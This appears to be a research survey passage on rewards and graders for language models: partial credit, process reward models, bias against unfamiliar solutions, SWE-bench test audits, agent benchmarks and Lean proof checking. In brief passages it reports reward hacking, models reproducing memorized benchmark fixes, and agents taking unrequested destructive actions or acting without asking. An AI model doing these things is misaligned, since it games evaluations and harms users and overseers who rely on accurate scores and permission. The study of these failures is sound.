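Partial credit causes trouble mainly when it outweighs getting the correct answer. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) first count how many intermediate results from one reference a solution reaches. They note that a failed attempt can then score higher than a correct solution that takes another path. They therefore treat an intermediate result as reached once a solution has reached everything that depends on it. Since every intermediate result leads to the final answer, a correct answer earns full credit.

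In the lamp problem, the points are 24 and 72:

| Solution | Simple count | With the new rule | *A* with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 2 | 2 | +0.71 |
| Wrong near-copy | 1 | 1 | −1.41 |
| Valid alternative | 1 | 2 | +0.71 |

The updates are now the same as with an outcome reward. But if no attempt reaches 72, one that reaches 24 still scores higher than one that reaches neither, so the model can learn from the difference.

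On artificial word problems of medium length, this method raised the success rate to 41.5%, compared with 8.4% for outcome reward. It also did better on the longest problems (19.1% against 9.1%) but worse on the shortest (65.2% against 68.4%). On real competition problems, it scored higher on one test (37.9% against 35.4%) and lower on another (53.5% against 56.0%).

Fu and colleagues prove that the best model under their reward is also the best under an outcome reward, if some model can reach the goal essentially every time. Their reward protects alternative methods only when an attempt succeeds. In one experiment, the problems were so hard and the length limit so tight that no attempt succeeded, and all reward came from reaching points in the reference. Training still worked well, but an unfinished solution by another method would have received no reward unless it passed through one of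 those points. Olympiad marking schemes have the same problem with partial credit.

### Several expert paths

With several reference solutions $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the reward for a solution *y* can be its best match:

$$R(y) = \max_j \; \text{overlap}(y, y_j)$$

Adding "48 times 1.5 is 72" as a second reference raises the alternative's reward to 1.0. The three rewards are then 1.0, 0.9 and 1.0, and the updates again match those from an outcome reward.

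Adding a reference can still fail if the score counts words. If the model writes "48 times 1.5 *equals* 72", four of the five words match the new reference, for an overlap of 0.8, which is below the wrong near-copy's 0.9. The updates become +1.22 for the exact copy, zero for the wrong answer and −1.22 for the correct alternative. Using several reference paths and comparing meaning therefore work best together.

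*Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) uses this kind of best match to train small models that solve sudokus and mazes. It warns that training every attempt toward one target can discourage other correct answers, so it trains each attempt toward the closest valid solution instead. The list of solutions need not be complete. However, these models don't write out arguments, and collecting five proofs is far harder for a mathematician than checking a maze is for a program.

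The evidence on giving language models several solutions per problem comes from training them to imitate those solutions. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) kept the training set at 300 solutions and found that two to five different solutions per problem worked better than one. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared 7,408 problems with one solution each to 463 problems with 16 approaches each. The smaller set of problems gave better results after later reinforcement learning. Varied solutions therefore seem to help training a good deal, even when the model sees fewer problems, but neither result shows what happens when the solutions are used to define a reward.

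*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) measures the variety directly by collecting human solutions to a problem, typically three to five, and counting how many of their methods appear among a model's correct attempts. On one combinatorics problem with four known methods, the baseline model used only one. Running this count before and after step matching would show whether the training had removed valid methods.

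The count would also need a comparison with outcome reward, which treats all correct methods equally but doesn't necessarily preserve them. *Poly-EPO* (2026) trained models on tasks with endless valid strategies, such as multiplying 343 by 67, where the numbers can be split in different ways. With standard GRPO, the model soon used only one strategy that worked.

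## Process reward models: whether dropping the reference removes the preference

A process reward model is given the problem and the steps written so far, but no reference solution, so it can't lower a step's score for differing from one. It may still have learned a preference for familiar solutions from its labeled training examples, much as reference-free translation metrics seem to have learned how good translations usually look. Developers have mostly gotten these labels from people who read the steps or from programs that try to finish the solution from each step, and either source can favor familiar solutions.

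### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues released PRM800K, the best-known set of human labels. It has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for competition problems. The labelers knew each problem's final answer but saw no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them toward one path. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024), however, read the standard solution before looking for the first serious error in a model's solution.

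Under the PRM800K instructions, a step is neutral if it is correct and reasonable in context and contains only computations that are easy to verify. It is positive if it also makes progress toward the solution. Any other step is negative.

These rules don't mention familiarity, but they could still lower the score of an unusual method. Its first step may be correct without showing clear progress toward the solution, which makes it neutral instead of positive. That has little effect on the score, since Lightman and colleagues got the best results when they counted neutral steps as positive. A correct step that is hard to verify lowers the score more, because its label is negative. They multiply the step scores to score the whole solution, so a single step at 0.5 halves the total.

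The choice of solutions to label also matters. To get the most from expensive labels, the researchers mainly showed people solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly. Only 14.2% of the labeled solutions ended correctly. If GPT-4 seldom completed some unusual method without a mistake, the training data would contain that method mostly in failed attempts. But steps before the first mistake still received good labels, and 73.1% of all steps counted as correct.

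When the resulting model chose the best of 100 attempts at recent exam questions in mathematics and science, the answer was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues also report that their model regularly found correct solutions to problems that the generator solved on only a few percent of its attempts. This is some evidence against a strong preference for common solutions. But the paper does not sort solutions by method, and a correct solution can be rare even if every attempt uses the textbook method, because the problem is long and most attempts contain an error.

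### Labels from trial completions

Human labels are expensive, so Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic test. They define a good step as one from which a model can reach the right answer. A second model, the *completer*, starts from the step in question and finishes the solution *N* times. The soft label is the share of those attempts that reach the known answer:

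$$y_{soft} = \frac{\text{completions with the right answer}}{N}$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 if none does.

Suppose the completer succeeds in seven of eight attempts after a standard step, and in one of eight after an unusual step that is equally valid. The soft labels are 0.875 and 0.125. The unusual step gets a seventh of the credit because this completer is worse at continuing from it, even though nobody compared either step with a reference.

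Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained their reward model on hard labels, under which both steps get a 1. This removes most of the penalty in the example, but not all of it. If the completer's true chance of success after a step is *p*, all eight attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸:

| Chance of finishing correctly | Average soft label | Chance of a hard label of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 0.875 | almost none |
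| 12.5% | 0.125 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 92% |

A valid step that the completer can almost never use will therefore usually be labeled a mistake. Here too, one low-scoring step gives the whole solution a low score, because the solution's score is the lowest score of any step.

How well a completer continues a solution depends on its training data. Peiyi Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand and compared these labels with the automatic ones. The automatic labels got markedly worse when the researchers removed those problems from the completer's training data. They conclude that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance. It would presumably learn the usual solutions too, which would make it better at continuing from standard steps than from unusual ones, though they didn't test that.

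A stronger completer could finish from more kinds of steps, so it would reject fewer valid ones. But it would also be better at repairing mistakes. If a solution says that half of 48 is 34, a strong completer may correct the error and reach 72, so the wrong step gets credit. It may also ignore a valid but unusual step and solve the problem its own way. Peiyi Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they varied the number of attempts. Their hard labels were 86% accurate with four attempts per step and less accurate with more, probably because the completer had more chances to recover from a bad step.

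Even so, their labels were better than some that came from reference solutions. One earlier method marked a step correct if a natural language inference model matched it to a reference step, and another marked it correct if its number appeared in a reference solution. These methods agreed with the hand labels on 61.3% to 75.6% of the steps, while trial completions with a 13-billion-parameter model reached 85.0%. But in *SPARE*, a language model that read the reference rejected far fewer correct steps than trial completions did. Dropping the reference seems to produce better labels than crude matching does, but worse labels than a judge that can use the reference sensibly.

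Peiyi Wang and colleagues also found that their reward model was better at choosing among solutions from open models than a reward model trained on PRM800K. They give two reasons: their data set was four times as large, and PRM800K contains solutions by GPT-4, which differ from those of the open models. If the second reason is right, a reward model is less reliable on solutions unlike those it was trained on, even when people labeled the training data.

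### Measured errors

Both sources of labels can thus produce a preference for familiar steps. Most of the measured errors, however, go the other way.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that the models' main fault is giving credit to wrong steps. They used PRMBench, a test set of labeled reasoning steps, with Qwen-PRM-7B, a widely used process reward model, as their baseline. They attribute the fault to training data in which correct steps greatly outnumber wrong ones. A model trained to label each step separately can do well on such data even if it labels too many steps correct.

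PRISM, the proposed remedy, trains the model on pairs of steps that follow the same opening, one correct and one wrong, and rewards it for scoring the correct step higher. Here are PRISM's results, along with those of other scorers listed in the paper.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| PRISM | 87.3% | 52.9% |
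| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

Qwen-PRM-7B accepted more than two thirds of the wrong steps but rejected fewer than one in twenty correct ones. GenPRM-7B had the opposite problem and rejected nearly half of the correct steps. Scorers that caught more errors generally rejected more correct steps too. PRISM reduced the acceptance of wrong steps by about a third but nearly tripled the rejection of correct ones.

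A small rate of false rejection per step also compounds over a whole solution. If a scorer accepts each correct step 95.4% of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes every step of a correct five-step solution with probability 0.954⁵, or 79%. At PRISM's rate of 87.3%, the probability is 0.873⁵, or 51%. False rejections matter less when a scorer compares solutions with one another, as PRISM is meant to do, than when it applies a fixed pass mark. Still, the calculation suggests that the change in false rejection has a larger effect than the per-step rates imply.

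Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whole solutions. They took sound worked solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right answer. They left out a premise, deleted a step, shuffled the steps, or had a language model write a circular argument. They compared the resulting 1,001 flawed solutions with 861 undamaged ones. They tried three process reward models, including Qwen's 7-billion-parameter one, and Jev, which judges the solution as a whole.

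These four models accepted 79.3% to 89.8% of the sound solutions and judged 41.6% to 67.8% of the flawed ones correctly. The Qwen model accepted the fewest sound solutions, 79.3%, which is close to the result of the five-step calculation. GenPRM-7B did much better on sound reasoning here than on PRMBench, so its 52.3% there may be due in good part to how that test is set up. General reasoning models accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions. They judged between 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) and 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) of the flawed ones correctly.

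Whether some of this credit is false depends on how much a solution has to spell out. In one problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution with a deleted step says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then that he rode 25 miles between the stops. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it because the missing step, 40 − 15 = 25, is easy to fill in. Sun and colleagues count this as an error. Many teachers would agree, but others would accept the solution. The 195 people in the study performed close to chance on solutions with a deleted step. Training a reward model to reject all such gaps would also lower its scores for experts who write briefly.

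Neither study can show whether the sound reasoning that the models rejected was unusual. Agrawal and colleagues count steps by whether they are correct, not by method. Sun and colleagues' sound solutions are the reference solutions supplied with the problems, which are very unlikely to use unusual methods. Process reward models rejected up to a fifth of these solutions, but the rate for valid alternatives is unknown.

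Sun and colleagues do give one reason to expect leniency. They found that reasoning models often grade by solving the problem first and then checking whether the answers agree. When they replaced the internal activity at the correct answer in four open models with the activity that a wrong answer produces, between 52% and 86% of the mistaken approvals became rejections. A judge that relies so heavily on the answer will tend to approve an unfamiliar method that gets the answer right, just as it approves a bad argument that does. This protection doesn't extend to proofs, which have no final answer to compare, or to unfinished solutions.

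### Why the lost solutions matter

Agrawal and colleagues give a mathematical reason for worrying less about false rejection. Suppose a model writes many solutions, a scorer accepts or rejects each, and a program picks one of the accepted ones. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct, α the share of incorrect ones the scorer accepts, and β the share of correct ones it rejects. With enough attempts, the chance that the chosen solution is correct is

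$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If β is zero, this is their ceiling, and false credit lowers it no matter how many solutions the model writes. If α is zero, the formula gives 1 for any β below 1, so false rejection only means that the model needs more attempts.

The second result holds only if the scorer never gives false credit, and no one has such a scorer. When *p* is 0.5 and α is 0.4, the ceiling is 71% if β is zero and 64% if β is 0.3.

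The formula also uses one average β for all correct solutions, but grader A from the section on translation metrics accepted 95% of valid solutions by familiar methods and only 40% of those by unfamiliar ones. If it never accepts an incorrect solution, and 10% of a model's correct solutions are unfamiliar, unfamiliar ones make up only 4.5% of those it accepts. If developers train the model to reproduce that mix and repeat the process, the share falls to 1.9% and then 0.8%. Every accepted solution is still correct, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the decline.

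PRISM's training method may add to this preference, although its designers didn't test for that. They created most of their wrong examples by taking a later step from the same solution and labeling it an incorrect next step. They say that such a step may be correct in itself but comes too early, like writing the root of a quadratic equation before the simplifications. This trains the model to detect gaps, but it could also train it to penalize a method that reaches the answer in fewer steps.

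The other risk comes from a filter that discards any pair in which the current model scores the wrong step above the correct one. The designers consider these pairs too hard to learn from reliably. Suppose the model gives an unfamiliar correct step 0.2 and a plausible wrong one 0.7. The filter would discard that pair, even though training on it would correct this kind of mistake.

When Agrawal and colleagues trained a small model with PRISM as its reward, it solved 42.5% of grade-school problems and 15.8% of a harder set. The same model trained with Qwen-PRM-7B solved 31.2% and 14.2%. On olympiad problems, the model trained with PRISM did slightly worse, solving 4.0% against 5.0%. That difference is too small to mean much, but unusual methods would be most useful on olympiad problems.

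### Common and rare paths

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, argue that a preference for common reasoning follows from how these rewards work. They represent reasoning as branching paths, where each step can lead to several others. A path is easy if the model is likely to take every step on it, and hard if at least one step is improbable. The reward for a step is the chance of reaching a correct answer from there, which is what Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate.

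They then prove that common paths get higher rewards than rare ones. On a problem that only a rare path can solve, selecting the highest-scoring attempt almost always fails once there are enough attempts. For example, if 40% of attempts take the common path, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts takes it is 1 − 0.6¹⁵, or more than 99.9%, and that attempt outranks any that takes a rare path.

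Bu and colleagues' theorem seems to contradict Agrawal and colleagues' theorem that more attempts overcome false rejection, but the two assume different scorers. Agrawal and colleagues' scorer only accepts or rejects, so a rare solution that it accepts has as good a chance as any other. Bu and colleagues' scorer ranks the solutions and always places a rare one second.

Bu and colleagues also ran a simulation with two possible states at each of four stages. These are the shares of paths that each method produced on the main task.

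| Method | Valid, common | Valid, rare | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection or training | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| Best of 15 by step scores | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Best of 15 by whole-path score | 21.0% | 7.3% | 71.7% |
| Training on outcome reward | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| The same, skipping paths already learned | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |

Step scores almost eliminated the rare paths, as the theory predicts. Scoring whole paths barely changed the mix of common and rare paths, although the paper lists it among the methods that favor easy paths too heavily. Outcome reward also removed most of the rare paths in relative terms, so the effect doesn't come from process supervision alone. Skipping paths that the model had already learned kept the original mix, but a third of the results were invalid.

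The proof relies on the strong assumption that a valid path's chance of being correct is proportional to how common it is, so it isn't surprising that rare paths get lower rewards. One of Bu and colleagues' examples doesn't fit this assumption well. To decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11, a model can compare the numbers from left to right, which is common, or do the arithmetic, which is rare. Both methods work for this question, but only the arithmetic works for comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0. Across the two questions, the rare method is correct more often, so a reward based on expected correctness should be higher for it.

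Their scorer also gives a path the same score on every problem of a given type. A real process reward model takes the problem as input, so it may detect that the usual method doesn't apply. Bu and colleagues say they do not claim that their results carry over directly to large models. Their argument is best read as showing how a preference could arise without a reference or a prejudiced reviewer, if the model fails more often when it uses rare methods.

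Experiments with larger models give only indirect support. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained to solve problems with diagrams was less accurate when step scores were added to the reward than with outcome reward alone. Its answers also became shorter and, in the researchers' view, relied more on simple heuristics. They attribute this to the reward model learning from its labels to give low scores to late steps in general, because steps after a first mistake rarely lead to a correct answer.

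Their solution keeps the outcome reward but reduces it for a correct answer if the step scores drop sharply at some point. This worked better, raising average accuracy on six tests from 54.7% to 58.2%. But an unfamiliar valid step could cause such a drop. Suppose the reduced reward is 0.5, and a group of four attempts has two ordinary correct solutions, one unusual correct solution with a drop, and one wrong answer. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the GRPO update described earlier, the unusual solution gets −0.30 instead of the +0.58 it would get with a full reward, so training makes this correct solution less likely.

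### Reasoning that people endorse

Some preference of this kind is deliberate. Lightman and colleagues valued process supervision partly because it encourages models to follow "a process endorsed by humans", which they expected to make the reasoning easier to interpret. They also thought it safer to reward good reasoning directly than to reward results, since a model trained on results may learn to exploit flaws in how people measure them. Their rule against computations that are hard to verify fits the aim of interpretability, since they wanted solutions that people can follow as well as correct ones.

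There is quite a strong case for not rewarding steps that reviewers can't follow. They can't tell whether such a step is brilliant or only sounds right, and Sun and colleagues' results show that bad reasoning can easily go unnoticed when the answer is right. If developers reward steps that no one understands, they will also reward some that only sound right, and models will learn to produce more of those.

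The drawback is that a reviewer may not know every correct method. This matters more in research than in grade-school arithmetic, where few methods are new to anyone. Sun and colleagues note that the best models can now solve open problems in mathematics on their own. A problem usually stays open because the methods experts know have failed on it, so its solution may well contain a step that looks wrong at first sight. A reward model that had learned to penalize such steps would make the model it trains worse at the problems where people most need help.

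Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to endorse a step. A reviewer may endorse it after checking that it follows, or because it looks like the steps in solutions they already know. Lightman and colleagues' reasons support the first kind of endorsement. If a careful reader can verify each step, a model's reasoning is just as easy to inspect when its method is new. Lightman and colleagues' decision to withhold reference solutions suggests they saw the difference between the two kinds of endorsement.

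### Wrong, hard to check, or unfamiliar

A low score for a step can therefore have three different grounds, which a single number doesn't distinguish. Here is an example of each:

- "*n*² is always even, so *n*² + *n* is even." This is wrong, as *n* = 3 shows.
- "2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287." This is true but hard to check, at least for a reader without a computer.
- "Two staircases with columns of 1, 2, …, *n* blocks fit together into a rectangle of *n* by *n* + 1, so *n*² + *n* is twice a whole number." This is a valid proof for positive *n* that anyone can check with a drawing, but many readers will not have seen it.

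The first step deserves a low score. A developer has good reason to mark down the second if they want reasoning that people can supervise, but not if they only want correct answers. In either case, they have no reason to mark down the third.

Existing labels tend to merge these grounds. In PRM800K, the negative label covers both wrong steps and correct steps that are hard to verify. Trial completions merge all three, since a completer may fail when the step is wrong, the remaining work is long, or the method is unfamiliar to it.

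*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and has a similar difficulty. One solution correctly used the fact that *x* − *y* divides *xᵐ* − *yᵐ*, but the Lean version of that step named the theorem in a form that Lean did not accept, so the step was labeled as a misapplied theorem. *LeanPRM* also marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. As training went on, the reward model flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench in 158 solutions, then 236, then 379. The researchers suspect that the different rules explain most of this, but they have not checked the early flags.

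Rewriting a low-scoring step can help show why the reward model scored it low. If the step is only hard to check, breaking it into smaller steps should raise its score, because each one is easy to verify. If the step is wrong, expanding it faithfully will expose the error. If experts accept every smaller step and the reward model still gives a low score, unfamiliarity is a likely cause. A stronger test would be to then train the reward model on other problems solved by the same method and see whether the score rises.

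The grounds still overlap in practice, because unfamiliar steps take longer to check. A labeler with two minutes per solution can confirm the factorization *n*(*n* + 1) at a glance but may not finish drawing the staircases. The staircase proof really is hard for that labeler to check, though it would not be with ten more minutes.

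## Code and formal proofs: checking the result in place of the path

A grader doesn't need to compare solution paths if it can check the result another way. Programs allow this because a computer can run them.

When OpenAI introduced Codex, an early model for writing code, researchers mostly scored such models by comparing their programs with a reference program, often using BLEU. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested this method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They had Codex write many programs for each of 164 small problems, ran them to see which were correct, and scored each against the reference with BLEU. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and broken programs often scored higher than working ones.

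One of the problems is to sum the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. The three programs in the table are invented, and the first is the reference. The score is the overlap ratio from the lamp problem, with every name, number and symbol counted as a word.

| Program | Overlap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 0 and x % 2 == 1)` | 1.00 | 12 |
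| `sum(x for i, x in enumerate(lst) if i % 2 == 1 and x % 2 == 1)` | 0.96 | 1 |
| `sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2)` | 0.57 | 12 |

Running the programs immediately shows that the second one is wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore scored Codex by tests, using an average of 7.7 per problem. They pointed out that developers also judge each other's code by tests, and that some researchers already scored programs that translate code this way.

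Tests also make variety useful. Chen and colleagues generated *n* programs for a problem, counted the number *c* that passed, and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would succeed:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

One of the smaller models tested did best on a single attempt when it was set to be fairly predictable. With 100 attempts, it did best when its choices were much more random, because only one of the varied programs had to work. Scoring by resemblance to a reference solution would have penalized most of that variety.

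### Tests written around one solution

A test can still depend on a reference if its author had a particular solution in mind. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of the bug, and its fix must pass hidden tests taken from the change that originally fixed the bug. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, partly to remove problems whose tests rejected correct fixes.

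Many such tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular implementation | 35.5% |
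| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The problems in the first row come closest to penalizing valid alternatives. One concerns a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure but ignores the type labels in its code. The developers' own fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import that function by name. The name isn't in the problem description, so a model can fix the bug completely and still fail because it gave its function another name or didn't need one.

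OpenAI selected problems that o3 found difficult, so 35.5% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It represents 49 problems, about a tenth of the 500, which is a large share when leading models differ by a few points. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95 problems, and the audit found 82 faulty problems.

Hidden references also reward models that have memorized them. In one problem, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions. A model that worked out its own fix could therefore score lower than one that had seen the developers' fix in training.

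OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review supervised by researchers found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while engineers found 249. Some tests were again too strict, but others checked too little and passed incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. It attributed part of the problem to the fact that the tests were originally written to check one specific change, not to define what any solution must do.

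Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good code either. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and found that the maintainers would have rejected many of them. METR counted every fix that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject, reasoning that the earlier expert review had probably removed most unfair tests. OpenAI's audit casts doubt on that assumption, at least for the harder problems.

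### Tool calls and final states

Agents act through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a function such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. One way to score an agent is to compare its calls with a recorded sequence. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) does this in its exact-match score. It also reports whether the agent used the required tools in the right order and whether the final answer was correct.

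A strict match can easily reject good work. For example, an agent that needs a customer's address and order history can usually look them up in either order. *AuditKIT* (2026), a set of scoring tools, therefore lets a reference list several valid routes, much as BLEU allows several translations, but someone still has to think of each route. It also pairs an agent's calls with the reference calls in the way that gives the most matches, so a poor early pairing can't make a correct run fail.

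The alternative is to check what the agent changed. *τ-bench* (2024) simulates customer service and compares the final database with the expected one. In one task, the agent must return a particular item and tell the customer two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes if the return is its only change to the database and both numbers appear in its messages, regardless of what it looks up or how it conducts the conversation.

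*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such checks are wrong. Three experts read complete records of agents' runs and judged whether each agent had done what the user asked. On 112 tasks from τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, the benchmark failed eight runs that the experts judged successful and passed three that they judged unsuccessful. In one false rejection, a user canceled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly said $708, but the benchmark's answer was $1,628, which included the canceled flights. In one case of false credit, a user asked to return two orders and the agent just transferred the user to a person. The agent passed because it left the database unchanged, which was the expected result.

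Vaghasiya and colleagues also built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which checks only the facts that matter to a task and uses a language model to judge qualities such as politeness. Experts judged 365 of 420 runs by six models to be successful. The benchmark rejected 19 of these, a false rejection rate of 5.2%, and passed none of the 55 failures. This is a good result, though the same researchers designed the benchmark and ran the comparison. They list relying too heavily on one sequence of actions among the faults of existing benchmarks, but they don't measure false rejection separately for strict sequence matching, so their figures can't show how much is gained by checking the final state instead.

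Some paths deserve a penalty even when they end in the right state, such as when an agent deletes a file without permission and then restores it. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko, 2026) examined the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a popular benchmark. That part checks the final state, so extra calls don't lower an agent's score. When Kovalenko counted unrequested destructive actions against the models, the leader among 11 models lost 14.5 points, though the ranking hardly changed.

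The same benchmark penalizes an agent for asking before it deletes something or makes a payment. The simulated user doesn't answer, so the agent never reaches the expected state and fails. In 322 of the 734 reference turns in the basic category, the reference takes a destructive action without asking. So even this check of the final state favors agents that act without asking, which is arguably the worse way to work.

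Training can combine the two kinds of score. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that several sequences of calls may be equally valid, and uses the reward

$$R = \alpha R_{path} + (1-\alpha) R_{state} - \gamma P_{length}$$

where the first term measures the match with the recorded calls, the second checks the final state, and the third penalizes long sequences. Suppose a valid alternative reaches the right state but matches only half of the recorded path, while a failed near-copy matches 90% of it. Ignoring length, the alternative gets 1 − 0.5α and the near-copy 0.9α. The alternative wins only if α is below about 0.71, so the choice of weight decides which of the two the model learns to repeat.

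### Any path that follows the rules

Formal proof checking avoids many of these difficulties because it verifies each step without favoring a particular approach. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, computers do the checking. A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof, which Lean expands into elementary inferences. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each inference follows from the axioms or from something already proved, without comparing it to a reference proof.

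Here is an example with two methods. A symmetric matrix is a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns are exchanged. The theorem is that if you multiply such a matrix *A* by itself, the diagonal entries of the result never have a negative sum. One proof changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries of *A*, called its eigenvalues, can be nonzero. The sum is then the sum of their squares. Another proof leaves the matrix alone and shows that the sum equals the squares of all its entries added together. For the matrix

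$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the first method gives 9 + 1 = 10. The second gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT the first proof in words and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned the second proof instead, and Lean accepted it. Lean would also accept a correct formal version of the first.

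The most famous recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, it says that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

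Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorem statements in the two versions are identical and that both proofs passed every check.

An overlap score would have treated the two texts as almost unrelated. Even if every line of the short version also appeared in the long one, in the same order, their overlap would be at most

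$$\frac{2 \times 76{,}000}{17{,}000{,}000 + 76{,}000} \approx 0.009$$

The short version is a rewrite of the long one, so the pair mainly shows that length and wording don't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. The matrix example is better evidence that the method doesn't matter either.

Nobody could have graded Alpöge's proof against a reference solution, because there wasn't one. On the day Alpöge's proof was released, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof that a colleague had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. It would have been a poor reference for grading any other proof.

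A Lean check is reliable only if the kernel has no serious bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. The remedy is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. For the Riemann hypothesis, these included two checkers that come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

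### What an accepted proof leaves open

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A careless Lean version might refer to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject every correct proof of Fermat's theorem submitted for it. If the formal statement is instead too weak, a solver gets credit for proving something easier.

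For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* before the proof existed, experts had vetted the version in Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Other statements are much harder to check. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, now has a Lean proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of these definitions.

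Lean also checks only the formal proof, not the written argument it may have come from. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty written proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof relied on the expression being equal to (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. But at *x* = 0 the expression is 1, while this factorization gives −1. ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), in its Lean version, which passed. If a grader had used that result to score the written proof, it would have given credit to a faulty proof.

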